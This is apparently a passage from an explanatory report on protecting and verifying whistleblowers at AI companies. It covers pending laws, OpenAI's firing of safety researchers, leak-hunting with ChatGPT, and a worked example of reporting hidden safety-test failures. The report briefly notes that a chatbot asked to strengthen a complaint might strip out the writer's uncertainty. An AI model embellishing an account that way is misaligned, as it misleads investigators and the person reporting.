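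Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors. The Senate referred it to a committee the same day, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed no further action in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, a draft called the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower provisions. At that point these were all still proposals, so employees could not rely on them.

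The bill would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this broader than California's threshold and say the defence amendment would also cover contractors. Both measures would make retaliation unlawful, but a ban on retaliation does not itself keep a source's name secret, and an employee who sues over retaliation normally has to say publicly that they made the report.

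**Independent advice.** Organisations outside the companies help AI workers decide whether and how to report. Psst, the nonprofit that worked on the employment proofs described earlier, offers an encrypted "digital safe" where people can leave information, and looks for others with similar concerns. Third Opinion lets insiders question outside experts anonymously, without revealing confidential material. A lawyer will usually learn the client's name but has a professional duty to keep it confidential, and can pass on an investigator's questions without naming the client. None of these services is known to have a published rule on AI-drafted accounts, but an adviser can ask the person how they wrote theirs.

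People can still lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), whose three writers include advisers to AI whistleblowers, describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn. One had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating an incident at the company. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

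OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "breach of trust". The researchers deny sharing anything outside the mandates of their jobs. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. But SB 53's whistleblower section does not name outside evaluators as recipients, so it may not protect an employee who talks to one.

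### Why AI companies are a special case

A company may tell only a handful of people that a model it is developing failed a safety test. If the news gets out, the company can look for the source by checking who knew the published facts, without considering the writing style.

To find leakers, OpenAI's security staff reportedly give news articles about the company to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It looks for files and conversations containing the published information and shows who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes this process, citing a February 2026 report in The Information. That report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

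Rewriting a memo would do little to hide a source from such a search, but the search could point to the wrong person. If 12 people opened a file and one of them told a friend on another team, who then spoke to a reporter, the search would list all 12 as possible sources and might miss the friend.

Staff at AI companies also use AI heavily in their work. A genuine internal report may be entirely AI-written, so a detector or watermark match is poor evidence that a leaked copy is fake. The company may have written its reports with the same chatbot it sells to the public, in which case a forger with a subscription could produce the house style without having seen an internal document. In the food delivery hoax, a former engineer noticed that the fake report did not read like a company document. That check is less reliable if real documents and forgeries come from the same model.

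Drafting a complaint with AI can also expose the source. If an employee pastes rough notes into the chatbot at work and asks for a clear complaint, a company that keeps the conversation will have the notes, the finished complaint, the time and the account name, which together identify the source more reliably than any style comparison could.

OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* lists time-stamped conversations and uploaded files among the data that a workspace owner can obtain from the version of ChatGPT sold to organisations. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant permission to retrieve conversation messages, so not every manager has access automatically.

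Deleting the chat may not keep it from the employer. Cyberhaven, which sells data-monitoring software, says in its *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation* that the employer can still retrieve a deleted conversation for up to 30 days. The employer may also have exported a copy before then. Somantix Ledger's *OpenAI Privacy Policy Data Preservation Admin Controls* reports that OpenAI changed its wording from saying that only users could view their conversations to saying that administrators could "view, access, export, and delete" them.

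These documents describe what OpenAI's customers can do, but not what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google records when its own staff use its models, or whether any of them searches those records for leakers. The Decoder mentions Slack, email and internal documents but not chatbot conversations. An AI company could still keep such logs, and someone planning to report it should assume that it does. A personal account is not a safe alternative if the employer provides that chatbot.

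The same logs could help an honest source in court, as they might have helped the witnesses in *Godwin*. A source can keep that benefit by saving their notes and drafts where the employer cannot access them.

### What each method can contribute

The methods below are used to answer different questions, so a good result from one cannot make up for a missing result from another. The last column lists the risks for a source who wants to stay anonymous to the employer.

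| Method | Question it answers | Main error | Risk to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style analysis | Does the writing resemble a particular person's? | After AI rewriting, it misses the author or points to somebody else | High, because the employer has the best samples for the same comparison |
| AI-text detector | Did a model probably produce the wording? | People treat a truthful, AI-polished report as a fake | Usually low, but whoever runs an online detector receives the text |
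| Watermark | Did a certain provider's model process the text? | Editing hides the mark, or people take a match as proof of invention | Low for a mark shared by all users, high for one tied to an account |
| Provenance metadata | When, and with what device or program, did somebody make or change the file? | Stripped or altered records make a genuine file look suspicious | High, because they may include names, locations and editing times |
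| Membership proof | Does the sender control an account at the company? | A real employee invents the story, or an outsider uses a stolen account | Moderate, rising as the group gets smaller |
| Identity check by a trusted intermediary | Does this person hold the job and have the access they claim? | The intermediary is fooled, or readers think they vouched for the allegation | Moderate, because one more person knows the name |
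| Corroboration by documents or second sources | Did the events happen? | The documents are forged, or the sources all repeat one person's story | Moderate to high, because questions to the company can reveal what leaked |

For a report from inside an AI company, an identity check and corroboration deserve most of the effort. Together they address whether the person could have seen what they describe and whether it happened, the two things an investigator most needs to know. If the source trusts nobody with their name, a membership proof is a reasonable substitute for the identity check, but it usually proves only employment, not access to what the source describes.

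Metadata and watermarks are worth checking when the dispute is about a file's age or history. AI-text detectors add little at companies whose honest staff also use AI. Style analysis is the least suitable method because it works best when the source has not disguised their writing, and an investigator who relies on it gives sources a reason to leave it undisguised.

Corroboration can also fail unnoticed if the sources are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second employee would confirm 50% of true allegations and 5% of false ones. Their confirmation would then make the odds that an allegation is true 10 times higher. But if they only heard the story from the first employee, they might confirm it 50% of the time whether or not it was true, and their confirmation would not change the odds. A reporter should therefore ask each source how they know.

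A large number of sources makes it harder to single anyone out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. That many people can establish that a worry is common inside the companies, but they cannot easily confirm a single test result that only six people have seen.

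### One report from notes to investigation

Suppose Leila tests models for dangerous abilities at a large AI company in California. The company announces that its new model passed all 20 tests of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Leila remembers seeing three failures on the results page on 3 March. A colleague has told her that a manager decided at a meeting to leave them out.

She uses her own computer at home to write down what she remembers, keeping what she saw separate from what the colleague told her. English is her second language, so she uses a small model running offline to correct the grammar. She saves both versions and takes no files from work.

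Leila then uses her personal phone to call a lawyer who advises AI staff. The lawyer checks her employment contract and badge on a video call, and asks her to explain how the tests work and who can open the results. Nobody else learns her name. The lawyer thinks the announcement may be a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. Leila can therefore report a suspected breach of the law to the attorney general without having to show that the model itself could kill more than 50 people.

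They have to decide how much to include. Forty people can open the results page, but only six attended the meeting. If the report mentions the meeting, the company may suspect those six and whoever they talked to, including Leila's colleague. They leave the meeting out for now, which weakens the report because it is the only evidence that somebody hid the failures deliberately.

The lawyer sends the attorney general's office a short account in Leila's corrected words. In a covering letter, the lawyer explains that the client has a job with access to the results, that a program corrected her grammar, and that the lawyer has her original notes. An investigator therefore has no reason to run a detector, and knows that the lawyer is vouching for Leila's job and not for the allegation.

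The investigator asks, through the lawyer, whether the client saw the failures herself and whether the company could have repeated the tests. Leila, the client, answers by phone that she saw three failures on the page but does not know whether anyone ran the tests again. The investigator now knows which records to look for. A chatbot asked to make her complaint stronger might have removed her uncertainty about the repeat tests.

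The investigator asks the company for all the safety test results for its last three models, because asking only for the results page of 3 March would reveal exactly what had leaked. The records show that the model failed three tests, the company made a fix, and the model passed two of the three when retested on 10 March. It never passed the remaining test. Leila was right that the announcement was false, but two of the failures she saw had an innocent explanation. A second tester, whom the investigator finds through the records and not through Leila, confirms that the model never passed the remaining test.

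The company still knows that somebody complained. It could search its files for matching information, as OpenAI reportedly does, but the broad request covers three models and hundreds of results that far more than 40 people have seen. It won't find a draft in its chatbot logs, because Leila never made one there.

If the company fires her anyway, she can sue. Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her regardless. Her saved notes and the lawyer's records can prove that she made the report, but not that the company knew it was hers. The better she has hidden her identity, the harder it will be to prove that the company knew.
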